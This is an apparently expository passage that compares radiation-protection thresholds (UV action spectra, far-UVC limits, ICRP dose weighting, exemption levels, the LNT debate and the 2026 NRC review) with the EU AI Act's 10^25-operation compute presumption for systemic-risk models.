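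It is less certain how much this contributes to damage in living cells. The first experiments used almost completely dry DNA, and *Electron interaction with laser-desorbed thymidine and guanine in the gas phase* notes that water strongly suppresses the breaks. The experiments undermine the assumption that a particle below the ionization energy of its target is harmless to it, but they don't imply that visible light, with photons of about 2 eV, breaks DNA strands. A molecule can capture a free electron in this way but not a photon, and the free electrons in tissue come mostly from ionizing radiation.

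### Weighting each wavelength

Regulators do not use a single cutoff for ultraviolet. They start from an action spectrum, a curve that shows how strongly each wavelength produces a given biological effect. ICNIRP's curve, S(λ), combines injuries to the eye and the skin. It equals 1 at 270 nm, where ultraviolet is most harmful, and less at every other wavelength. Multiplying the light at each wavelength by its weight and adding up the results gives the effective irradiance:

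E_eff = Σ E_λ · S(λ) · Δλ

Here E_λ is the power that reaches each square metre per nanometre of wavelength, and Δλ is the width of each wavelength interval. ICNIRP recommends that the effective exposure, E_eff multiplied by time, should not exceed 30 joules per square metre (J/m²) within eight hours. The longest permitted exposure in seconds is then

t_max = 30 / E_eff.

The European Union has made this limit binding for workers exposed to artificial sources, and *Annex I Non-coherent optical radiation* gives a weight for each nanometre from 180 to 400. Suppose a worker stands near a lamp that emits at three wavelengths:

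| Wavelength (nm) | Irradiance (W/m²) | Weight S(λ) | Weighted irradiance (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.00500 |
| 300 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.00600 |
| 365 | 1.00 | 0.00011 | 0.00011 |
| Total | 1.03 | | 0.01111 |

The worker may stay for 30 / 0.01111 ≈ 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes. About 97% of the lamp's ultraviolet is at 365 nm, but it contributes only 1% of the weighted total, so total power is a very poor measure of the danger. A separate limit of 10,000 J/m² on unweighted UVA protects the lens of the eye from cataracts. This lamp would take 10,000 seconds to reach it, so the shorter 45-minute limit applies.

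ICNIRP originally based the 30 J/m² limit on short-term injuries to the cornea and skin. Later analyses indicated that the risk of delayed effects below the limit is extremely small or undetectable. For sunlight, the limit is roughly half the dose that just reddens fair skin. At a UV index of 8, common at midday in a southern European summer, an unprotected person would reach it in about 8 to 11 minutes. ICNIRP acknowledges that outdoor workers will rarely stay within the limit, and that most people's skin can tolerate more, since black skin typically takes over seven times as much ultraviolet to redden as very fair skin. The limit is a ceiling for the eye, because its tolerance does not vary in this way.

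### Far-UVC and the problem of depth

If photon energy determined the danger of ultraviolet, the permitted exposure would fall steadily as wavelengths got shorter. Dividing 30 J/m² by the weight at each wavelength shows that it falls and then rises again:

| Wavelength (nm) | Photon energy (eV) | Weight S(λ) | Permitted exposure in 8 hours (J/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 315 | 3.9 | 0.003 | 10,000 |
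| 300 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 100 |
| 270 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 30 |
| 254 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 222 | 5.6 | 0.1316 | 228 |
| 200 | 6.2 | 0.03 | 1,000 |

A 222 nm photon has about 1 eV more energy than a 270 nm photon, yet ICNIRP permits over seven times as much exposure to 222 nm light. *Re-Evaluation of Rat Corneal Damage by Short-Wavelength UV* explains that proteins absorb short wavelengths so strongly that 222 nm light stops in the outermost layer of skin, which consists of dead cells. Light at 254 nm, the wavelength of conventional disinfection lamps, reaches living cells and is close to DNA's absorption peak.

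Which ultraviolet wavelength is more harmful depends on how deep the vulnerable cells are. *On the Use of Far-UVC Radiation for Disinfection* (Udovicic, Sperfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on transparent roundworms that illustrates this. At 200 and 400 J/m², light at 222 nm severely damaged nerve cells one or two micrometres below the worm's surface, and light at 254 nm did not. But the 254 nm light damaged egg cells 20 to 60 micrometres down.

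This has made far-UVC, the band from 200 to about 235 nm, attractive for disinfecting the air in occupied rooms. A dose of only 12 to 17 J/m² at 222 nm inactivates 99.9% of two common human coronaviruses. But the lamps also emit longer wavelengths, so they need good filters. If 1% of a lamp's output leaked through at 270 nm, that light would account for about 7% of the weighted exposure. An early study with an unfiltered lamp found skin reddening in volunteers and DNA damage in the deepest layer of their epidermis.

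The permitted exposure at 222 nm is now in dispute. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a professional body that recommends workplace limits, used the same values as ICNIRP for decades. In 2022 it raised them sharply and separated the eye from the skin, in what Ophthalmology Times' *Expanding the focus of UVC light as an infection prevention tool* describes as the first revision below 240 nm in nearly 50 years. The effect is easiest to see for a lamp that delivers 0.05 W/m² at 222 nm to a person in the room:

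| Limit at 222 nm | Permitted exposure (J/m²) | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| ICNIRP, eyes and skin | 228 | 76 minutes |
| ACGIH, eyes | 1,607 | 8.9 hours |
| ACGIH, skin with the eyes protected | 4,790 | 26.6 hours |

An office worker would have to leave the room after little more than an hour under ICNIRP's limit, but could stay all day under ACGIH's.

ACGIH adopted curves that David Sliney and Bruce Stuck had proposed in 2021. Sliney and Stuck argued that the old limits relied on a 1974 study whose equipment mixed a wide range of wavelengths, which made the action spectrum too flat. Newer experiments suggested that people could tolerate far more. *Far-Ultraviolet Light at 222 nm Affects Membrane Integrity* cites a study that put the dose needed to injure a rat's cornea at 35,000 to 50,000 J/m², and another in which the skin of 20 volunteers did not redden after doses of up to 5,000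 J/m².

Udovicic and colleagues agree that the old limits appear conservative but doubt that the newer studies are good enough to justify replacing them. Some experimenters tested the light on themselves. Others may have measured the dose with meters calibrated for 172 nm, which give a false reading at 222 nm without a correction. Reddening is an incomplete test because doses too low to cause it can still produce dimers. Many of the relevant papers list conflicts of interest.

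The objections are stronger for the eye than for the skin, because the cornea has no layer of dead cells to protect it. In one study that Udovicic and colleagues review, five volunteers received eye exposures of up to 750 J/m², less than half of ACGIH's limit. They reported discomfort, watering eyes and mild pain, which started about two hours after exposure began and disappeared within 11 hours. Six months of follow-up found no lasting damage. For skin, a long-term study of mice found no increase in cancer, though nobody has comparable data on people.

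Much of the German opposition concerns who would be exposed. Germany's Commission on Radiological Protection (SSK) notes in *Risks of using far-UVC radiation for disinfection in the presence of people* (2023) that keeping to the limits does not always protect employees who are especially sensitive to ultraviolet. An employer can make special arrangements for them, but a railway station operator cannot do so for every passenger. Tests on patients with light-sensitivity disorders offer some reassurance. At doses within ICNIRP's limits, 37 of 46 patients reacted to 365 nm light, but none of those tested at 222 nm reacted. The tests covered only short-term skin effects.

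ICNIRP has not followed the American revision. In its *Annual Report 2025*, it lists long-term exposure below 280 nm among the gaps it intends to address in its laser guidelines, and says that guidance on the chronic effects of ultraviolet light is nearly complete.

### Heating and the meaning of "non-ionizing"

Radio waves, which are also below the ionizing boundary, can harm people in a second way, by heating them. ICNIRP's 2020 guidelines limit the power absorbed by the whole body to 0.08 watts per kilogram for members of the public, averaged over 30 minutes. They limit power because blood and sweat carry heat away, so the same energy does less harm when absorbed slowly. The ultraviolet limit instead applies to total exposure over eight hours, because dimers accumulate until cells repair them.

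"Non-ionizing" radiation therefore lacks one mechanism of harm, but it is not necessarily safe. A lamp that emits no photons above 10 eV will not cause ordinary ionization, but an inspector still has to check whether its light can link neighbouring DNA bases or burn the skin. Radiation protection institutions largely accept this. ICNIRP's *Principles for Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection* (2020) adapts the principles used for ionizing radiation to cover the whole spectrum consistently. In 2026 the World Health Assembly adopted a resolution calling for protection from both ionizing and non-ionizing radiation, according to ICNIRP's *WHO Resolution on Radiation Protection* (2026).

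### Weighted exposure under the five conditions

Ultraviolet damage has a clear mechanism but doesn't begin suddenly at any one wavelength. The weight ICNIRP assigns to ultraviolet light falls a hundredfold between 300 and 315 nm and another hundredfold by 400 nm. A cutoff anywhere along this slope would be arbitrary. A cutoff at 315 nm, for instance, would exclude most of the light from modern sunbeds, which emit mainly UVA.

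Photon energy fails the condition of *ordering*, because far-UVC photons carry more energy than longer-wavelength UVC photons but do less harm to skin and eyes. Weighting exposure by wavelength restores the ordering, so 20 J/m² of effective exposure is worse than 10 whatever mixture of wavelengths produced it. But each weighting curve works for only one kind of tissue, so ACGIH now needs one for the eye and another for the skin, much as AI developers set separate capability thresholds for different dangerous tasks.

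The action spectrum is also less stable than an ionization energy. ACGIH, for example, raised its exposure limit for the eye at 222 nm sevenfold. Regulators can calculate a photon's energy exactly, but they have to estimate its effect on the cornea from experiments, and better experiments can change that estimate substantially.

*Separation* is also poor. Everyday exposure to sunlight ranges from almost none to many times the limit, so the limit works only as a cap. There is no empty band like the one that makes the exact position of the ionizing boundary matter so little.

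Weighted exposure is less *measurable* than photon energy, because it depends on a lamp's full spectrum and on how long each person stays near it. Safety standards avoid having to track each person's time by classifying the lamp. Under the international standard that ICNIRP describes, a technician measures most ultraviolet lamps at 20 centimetres and calculates how long a person there would take to reach the exposure limit. The lamp is exempt if the time is more than 30,000 seconds and high-risk if it is less than 1,000. For the three-wavelength lamp in the example above, the time would be 2,700 seconds if the measurements were made at that distance, which would make it moderate-risk. These hazard classes have fixed cutoffs, but the cutoffs apply to a quantity that already includes the biological effect of each wavelength.

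## Dose limits, weighting factors and exemptions

Regulators decide how strictly to control ionizing radiation mainly by dose, which depends on how much radiation people receive, what kind it is and which organs it reaches. A dentist and a reactor operator work under very different rules, but photon energy explains little of the difference. Compared with a 10 eV photon, dental X-rays have thousands of times the energy, and gamma rays from a nuclear reactor can have a hundred thousand times the energy. Both are ionizing wherever the boundary lies between 10 and 33 eV.

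### From absorbed dose to effective dose

Harm from radiation depends on more than the absorbed dose, which is measured in grays. A gray of alpha particles does more damage than a gray of X-rays, and a gray to the lungs causes more cancer than a gray to the skin. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose recommendations most countries follow at least in part, corrects for both differences.

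It first multiplies the absorbed dose by a radiation weighting factor, w_R, which gives the equivalent dose to a tissue T:

H_T = Σ w_R · D_T,R

Here D_T,R is the average dose that the tissue absorbs from radiation of type R. ICRP then multiplies the equivalent dose to each tissue by a tissue weighting factor, w_T, and adds up the results. The sum is the effective dose:

E = Σ w_T · H_T

Equivalent and effective dose both have the sievert (Sv) as their unit. The current radiation weighting factors come from ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007):

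| Radiation | w_R |
|---|---|
| Photons of any energy | 1 |
| Electrons | 1 |
| Alpha particles | 20 |
| Neutrons of 0.001 MeV | 2.5 |
| Neutrons of 0.1 MeV | 10 |
| Neutrons of 1 MeV | 20.7 |
| Neutrons of 10 MeV | 8.8 |

Alpha particles have a high factor because they stop within a few hundredths of a millimetre of tissue. They create ion pairs close together and often break DNA in several neighbouring places, which a cell has trouble repairing. Photons have a factor of 1 whatever their energy, so a gamma ray of 10 million eV has the same factor as an X-ray with a thousandth of its energy. Energy still affects how deeply a photon penetrates, but the absorbed dose to each organ already reflects that.

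Neutron energy does matter, and ICRP used to handle it with fixed cutoffs. Under the older values, which ICRP (2003) proposed replacing, neutrons between 10,000 and 100,000 eV had a factor of 10, and those just above 100,000 eV had a factor of 20. Nothing in a cell changes abruptly at that energy. The 2007 recommendations use a smooth curve instead, much like the action spectrum for ultraviolet. For neutron energies E_n below 1 MeV (one million eV), it is

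w_R = 2.5 + 18.2 · exp(−[ln E_n]² / 6),

with E_n in MeV. The factor is now about 10 on both sides of the old step.

The tissue weighting factors add up to 1, and each reflects an organ's share of the long-term harm, mostly cancer. In GreenFacts' *Tissue weighting factors according to ICRP 103*, red bone marrow, colon, lung, stomach and breast have 0.12 each. The gonads have 0.08, and the bladder, oesophagus, liver and thyroid have 0.04 each. Skin, brain, bone surface and salivary glands have 0.01 each, and the remaining organs share 0.12.

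Suppose that five people each receive an absorbed dose of 1 milligray (mGy), either in one organ or throughout the body:

| Exposure | Equivalent dose (mSv) | Tissue weight | Effective dose (mSv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, skin only | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gamma rays, thyroid only | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gamma rays, whole body | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alpha particles, lungs only | 20 | 0.12 | 2.4 |
| 1 MeV neutrons, whole body | 20.7 | 1 | 20.7 |

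The largest effective dose is about 2,000 times the smallest, although every irradiated kilogram absorbed the same energy. Even among the three photon exposures, the largest is a hundred times the smallest.

These factors are expert judgements, and ICRP has changed them as the evidence changed. It gave the breast a weight of 0.15 in 1977, 0.05 in 1990 and 0.12 in 2007. In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a rule titled *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*. According to the proposal, American rules still rely mostly on the 1977 methods, and the rules for reactor effluents use methods from 1959. The proposal would let operators use newer methods without individual approval, so two plants could record different effective doses for the same exposure.

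### Limits for workers, the public and patients

| Yearly limit | ICRP | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, effective dose | 20 mSv averaged over five years, at most 50 mSv in any one | 50 mSv |
| Public, effective dose | 1 mSv | 1 mSv |
| Workers, skin | 500 mSv | 500 mSv |
| Workers, lens of the eye | 20 mSv averaged over five years, at most 50 mSv in any one | 150 mSv |

eCFR's *Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2022) reproduces the federal code that contains the American figures. ICRP cut its recommended limit for workers from 50 to 20 mSv around 1990, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept its limit at 50 mSv, citing its own regulatory experience. The limit reflects a judgement about how much risk a job may carry, because the Commission chose it so that a worker's risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly equal the risk of death in industries without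 radiation.

The limits leave out medical treatment and natural background radiation, which averages about 2.4 mSv a year worldwide. A CT scan of the abdomen typically gives a patient around 8 mSv, eight times the yearly limit for the public, but is lawful because a doctor expects it to do more good than harm. X-ray photons of the same energy can therefore fall under a limit of 50 mSv if they reach the technician, 1 mSv if they reach a visitor in the corridor, and no limit if they reach the patient.

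### Exclusion, exemption and licensing

Most countries model their radiation controls on GSR Part 3, the basic safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Radiation Protection and Safety of Radiation Sources* (Urso, 2025), a training course on the standards, defines a radiation source as anything that may cause radiation exposure. This definition covers almost everything, since bananas, granite and human bodies are all slightly radioactive. Regulators therefore need ways to leave some sources out of regulation and to match the regulatory burden on the rest to the risk.

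GSR Part 3 excludes exposures that nobody can sensibly control, such as the dose from potassium-40 in the body. In an adult, about 4,000 potassium-40 atoms decay each second, giving a dose of about 0.17 mSv a year. This exposure is entirely excluded from control even though some of the decays emit gamma photons of 1.46 million eV, nearly 150,000 times the 10 eV boundary.

Exemption frees a source from some or all requirements because the risk is too low to be worth regulating. If a source is not exempt, the operator must at least notify the regulator of what it intends to do. Notification alone is enough if doses are likely to be a small fraction of the limits and an accident would have negligible consequences. Registration is a simple form of permission, suitable for equipment such as dental X-ray machines, whose design provides most of the safety. Licensing covers the rest, including nuclear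 reactors and the powerful sources used to inspect welds. A licence requires a detailed safety assessment and has conditions specific to the site.

The dose criterion for exemption in GSR Part 3 is that the regulator should expect nobody to receive more than about 10 microsieverts (µSv) a year from the source. That is 1% of the public limit, and less than a tenth of the dose from the potassium in a person's body. NCRP has long used the same figure for a negligible yearly dose, according to slides NCRP (2025) presented to the US regulator.

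An inspector can't read a future dose off a jar of radioactive material. Analysts therefore work backwards from 10 µSv, estimating how people might inhale, swallow or stand near each radionuclide, and derive an activity that would keep the dose that low. Activity is the number of decays a second, in becquerels (Bq). For moderate quantities of material, GSR Part 3 gives these levels:

| Radionuclide | Main radiation | Exempt total activity (Bq) | Exempt concentration (Bq per gram) |
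|---|---|---|---|
| Tritium | Weak electrons | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Carbon-14 | Electrons | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Cobalt-60 | Gamma rays of 1.17 and 1.33 MeV | 100,000 | 10 |
| Caesium-137 | Gamma rays of 0.66 MeV | 10,000 | 10 |
| Americium-241 | Alpha particles | 10,000 | 1 |

Material is exempt if it is below either level. The exempt activity for tritium is 100,000 times that for americium-241, mostly because americium gives a much larger dose per becquerel inside the body. An adult would have to swallow about 560,000 Bq of tritium in water to receive 10 µSv, but only about 50 Bq of americium. Photon energy does not predict the exempt levels. Cobalt-60 emits gamma rays with about twice the energy of those from caesium-137, yet its exempt activity is ten times higher. The levels are rounded to powers of ten, which may explain part of that gap.

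Regulators can also depart from the table. IAEA's *Application of the Concept of Exemption* separates generic exemption, which uses the published levels, from case-by-case exemption. For bulk materials that contain natural radionuclides, such as ores, an IAEA leaflet gives a criterion of about 1 mSv a year, a hundred times the usual one. In the European Union, authorities may set higher levels for specific applications, according to the annex that EU Monitor reproduces. A late draft of the international guidance, IAEA (2023), has a chapter on verifying, revising and revoking exemptions.

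Household smoke detectors show why this flexibility is useful. Many contain about 30,000 Bq of americium-241, three times the exempt activity. But the americium is in a sealed source that people can't easily touch, and a regulator can exempt the whole product after approving its design.

GSR Part 3 automatically exempts electronic tubes, and other radiation generators of an approved type, if the maximum energy of their radiation is no more than 5,000 eV. That limit is 500 times the 10 eV boundary for ionizing radiation. The owner of a tube that emits 4,000 eV X-rays therefore doesn't have to notify the regulator, although the X-rays are ionizing.

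The likely reason is shielding. A 5,000 eV photon can cross about 20 centimetres of air but travels only about 0.03 millimetres through ordinary glass on average, so a tube wall two millimetres thick stops practically all of them. A device with more energetic radiation can still qualify for exemption if the dose rate 10 centimetres from its surface is at most 1 µSv an hour. Old colour televisions worked at around 25,000 volts and could generate X-rays of up to 25,000 eV, but thick glass kept most of them inside.

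### Tissue reactions and the lens of the eye

High doses of radiation kill many cells at once. A tissue can lose some of its cells without failing, so skin burns, radiation sickness and cataracts appear only above a certain dose and become more severe as the dose rises. Radiation protection specialists call these effects tissue reactions.

Limiting effective dose does not reliably prevent local injuries such as skin burns. Suppose a beam delivers 10 Gy of X-rays to 1% of a person's skin, enough to cause a burn. Averaged over the whole skin, this is 0.1 Gy, or an equivalent dose of 100 mSv. Multiplying by the skin's weighting factor of 0.01 gives an effective dose of 1 mSv, the same as the yearly limit for the public. Regulators therefore set separate limits for the skin and the lens of the eye, and apply the skin limit to the small area of skin that receives the highest dose.

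In its review of tissue reactions, ICRP defines a threshold dose as the dose at which 1% of people show the effect, so some people react at lower doses.

ICRP has also had to lower one of these thresholds substantially. Its earlier threshold for cataracts that impair vision was 5 Gy for a single exposure and more than 8 Gy for exposure spread over many sessions, according to the International Radiation Protection Association's position paper, IRPA (2013). Many of the older studies had followed people for too short a time, since cataracts can take decades to develop.

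Newer studies covered Japanese atomic bomb survivors, Chernobyl clean-up workers and American radiologic technologists. The German review SSK (2009) concluded from them that the threshold was very probably below 0.8 Gy. In many cases the statistical range of possible thresholds included zero, so the data did not rule out that every dose, however small, adds some risk.

In April 2011 ICRP lowered the threshold to 0.5 Gy, a tenth of the old value for a single exposure. It also cut the recommended limit for workers' eyes from 150 to 20 mSv a year. A heart surgeon who works beside an X-ray beam could now be over the limit with the same exposure as before.

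Countries have responded differently. Japan's Radiation Council recommended a new approach to protecting the lens in 2018, and the government amended its regulations in 2021, according to an updated handbook from Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2013). The United States still allows 150 mSv a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defends this limit on the grounds that the new findings are preliminary and that the yearly limit is less than half of the 0.5 Gy threshold. The comparison is misleading, because ICRP applies the threshold to doses that build up over years as well as to single exposures. A worker who received 150 mSv of X-rays to the eye every year would reach 0.5 Gy after three years and four months, compared with 25 years at 20 mSv a year.

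The American proposal would, however, remove cataracts from the examples in the legal definition of an effect with a threshold, because recent research suggests that cataracts may occur at random, as cancer does.

### Cancer and the linear no-threshold model

Cancer differs from a burn in that a higher dose makes it more likely, but not more severe. Regulators assume that the added risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, an assumption known as the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. ICRP puts the average risk of fatal cancer at about 5% per sievert, so

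added risk ≈ 0.05 × effective dose in sieverts.

A dose of 50 mSv then adds a risk of 1 in 400. A dose at the public limit of 1 mSv adds a risk of 1 in 20,000, and a dose at the exemption criterion of 10 µSv adds a risk of 1 in 2 million.

The evidence comes largely from the atomic bomb survivors, whose cancer rates rise in proportion to dose down to about 100 mGy. Below that, statistical variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect. ICRP, as quoted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says the model has "considerable, although not decisive, support" from studies of exposed people.

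Simple arithmetic shows how quickly the evidence runs out. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. In a group of N people, chance makes that share vary with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / N), or 0.4 / √N. For an added risk r to stand out by two standard deviations, the group must therefore contain at least

N = (0.8 / r)² people.

At 100 mSv, r = 0.005 under the linear model, and researchers would need about 26,000 people. At 10 mSv they would need 2.6 million, and at 1 mSv 256 million. Even these numbers are enough only if the exposed people smoke, eat and age exactly like everyone else. A study of people exposed to 1 mSv could therefore hardly confirm the model, or refute it by finding no extra cancers.

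The argument for the model at low doses is therefore biological. A single electron crossing a cell's nucleus can cause a double-strand break. At 1 mGy of gamma rays, roughly one such track crosses each nucleus, so lowering the dose further mainly reduces the number of nuclei hit and leaves the damage in each much the same. The commission's staff reasoned in 2012 that a threshold could exist only if DNA repair were completely effective at low doses, or if a single track could do no harm.

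Critics reply that cells have other defences, which need not work in proportion to dose. Cells can repair DNA, destroy themselves when badly damaged or become more resistant after a small dose. Some critics also argue for hormesis, the idea that low doses are beneficial. In 2015 three petitions, based partly on hormesis, asked the commission to abandon the linear model and raise the public limit a hundredfold, to 100 mSv. The commission rejected them in 2021, noting that no authoritative scientific advisory body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

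### The American review

President Trump reopened the question in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, in which he told the commission to reconsider both the linear model and the principle that operators should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The order said that these models "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results", such as requiring protection against doses below natural levels, according to the American Institute of Physics' news service. Trump also told the commission to consider determinate limits, meaning fixed doses below which no further precautions would be needed.

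The commission published its response on 15 July 2026. It would keep the linear model because it found no alternative with enough scientific support to use in regulation. It also declined to adopt fixed limits for cancer risk, since scientists have not agreed on any threshold. It cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that a threshold, if one exists, would be no higher than 10 mSv. A fixed limit below such a threshold would be at most a fifth of the 50 mSv that American workers may now receive, so fixed limits might have had the opposite of the intended effect.

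The commission does propose to drop ALARA. It argues that the principle has no clear stopping point, so inspectors and operators have come to treat any possible dose reduction as compulsory, however small the benefit. It would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which precautions become stricter at set doses as a worker nears the limit. The US Department of Energy had already removed ALARA from its own rules in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

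The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the exposure standards were not changing (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). That is true of the general limits, but the proposal would let operators apply for higher public limits in individual cases and let workers exceed certain yearly limits if their doses over several years stayed within bounds.

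Supporters of more radical change think the commission kept too much. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, wants it to order a scientific review, with a deadline, to decide whether a threshold or hormetic model fits the evidence better. Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research centre, has argued for ending ALARA and raising dose limits, according to the American Nuclear Society's *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits*.

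Opponents see a contradiction in keeping the model while dropping the principle that follows from it. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that the commission has confirmed the science and weakened the protection anyway. Pappas (2026) points out in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. McGuire writes that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which favours new reactors, also supports keeping the linear model, though the group has concerns about other parts of the rule.

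The opponents' objection is serious because the limits alone allow a substantial risk. By the linear model, 30 years at 1 mSv a year adds about 0.15 percentage points to a worker's risk of fatal cancer, while 30 years at the American limit of 50 mSv adds about 7.5. Much of workers' protection has therefore come from pressure to keep doses well below the limit. Whether doses rise will depend on how strict the new intermediate steps are, and the commission has left many of those details to guidance. The commission estimates that the whole rule would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, a small sum for the sector, but this excludes benefits it could not quantify.

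The review has also run late. The executive order required final rules by 23 November 2026, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public meeting notice. As of 1 September, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 17 February 2027 as the date for the final radiation rule.

### Dose under the five conditions

The photon-energy boundary determines which body of rules applies to a source, while dose, activity and purpose determine how strict those rules are. Dose works well for setting strictness even though no dose limit defines a hazard class by itself. No new mechanism of harm begins at 1, 20 or 50 mSv. The thresholds for tissue reactions come closer to defining a hazard class, since a burn requires many cells to die, but they vary with individual sensitivity.

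Effective dose was designed to let regulators rank different radiation exposures, such as alpha particles in the lungs and X-rays to the skin, on one scale. The ranking depends on weights that experts revise. The scale covers only cancer and hereditary harm, so it cannot be used to assess a skin burn.

The threshold for the lens of the eye was lowered by 90% because of better evidence, which suggests that dose thresholds may not be stable (*stability*). *Separation* is also poor because doses range continuously from natural background to far above the limits, though this matters little for a cap.

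Radiation rules still contain many simple cutoffs because effective dose can't be measured directly inside living organs and always has to be calculated. An inspector can check an activity of 10,000 Bq or a maximum energy of 5,000 eV far more easily, so regulators use such figures as proxies for dose. This is safe because they derived the figures from a dose and can make exceptions for sources that don't fit. Similarly, a training-compute threshold could determine whether an AI law applies to a model, while evidence about the model's abilities and uses could determine what its developer must do.

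## The European Union's presumption at 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act treats AI models much as radiation regulators treat small sources. Both use an easily checked figure to determine whether supervision starts, and both let the operator argue for an exception. The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and puts stricter duties on those it classifies as posing "systemic risk". Models usually enter that class by exceeding 10^25 training operations, but the class is based on what a model can do.

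### Classification, rebuttal and designation

Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model belongs to the class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmark tests, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Compute first appears in the next paragraph, which requires officials to presume that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

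The European Commission's *Recital 111* reproduces an explanatory passage from the front of the Act that defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition is relative, so an unchanged model can stop meeting it when its rivals improve. Water's ionization energy does not depend on other molecules in this way. The recital calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and describes the threshold as initial.

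The AI Act does not derive the number from any level of harm, whereas analysts calculated the exempt activity for americium from a dose of 10 microsieverts. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) think legislators probably chose 10^25 to capture the most advanced models of the time.

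A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. In the notification, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. These arguments must concern the model's capabilities, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The developer bears the burden of proof, and the model stays in the systemic-risk class if the arguments are too weak.

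According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, if the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. A developer that ignores its duties while waiting for an answer therefore risks having been in breach the whole time.

The timing also makes an early rebuttal difficult. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know a model will exceed the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins. Nobody can test the model then because it doesn't exist yet, but Article 52 provides for the developer to submit its arguments with the notification. Erben and colleagues recommend two further submissions, one after training and one when the model is final, which would at least give the Commission some test results.

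Below the threshold, the burden of proof shifts to the Commission. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, using the criteria reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. The last criteria concern reach, and officials presume that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

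The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. User numbers don't fit that division because they measure exposure, like a count of the people who work near an X-ray machine. The Commission could designate a model with fairly ordinary abilities because so many businesses depend on it.

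The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 gives no such right to a developer whose model entered the class through its compute. As the article is worded, a model that was among the best in the world when its developer notified the Commission could stay in the class long after dozens of others had overtaken it.

### The 10^23 guideline, modified models and the changes of 2026

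The Commission also uses a compute threshold to help decide which models count as general-purpose under the Act. Its draft guidelines proposed 10^22 operations, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick. The final guidelines of July 2025 use 10^23 and also require that the model can generate language or turn text into images or video.

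| Training compute | Usual status | How the status can change |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^23 | Not general-purpose | The model can competently do a wide range of tasks |
| 10^23 to 10^25 | General-purpose | The model is too narrow, or the Commission designates it as a systemic risk |
| Above 10^25 | General-purpose with systemic risk | The developer rebuts the presumption |

A speech-transcription model, for example, might exceed 10^23 operations and still be too narrow to count as general-purpose. Developers in the middle row have to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers in the bottom row must also test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These developers cannot use the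 exemptions for open-source models.

Thousands of companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25. Ordinary fine-tuning uses around 1% of the original compute, far below the threshold.

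Read literally, this rule leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company has added only 22% of the original compute, so it would not become a provider. The Commission says it will always assess the specifics of each case, and it could designate the model. The guidelines are also not binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

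None of these numbers changed in 2026. A regulation amending the Act entered into force on 27 July, but it mainly gives organisations more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the regulation did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, and the consolidated Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25 operations.

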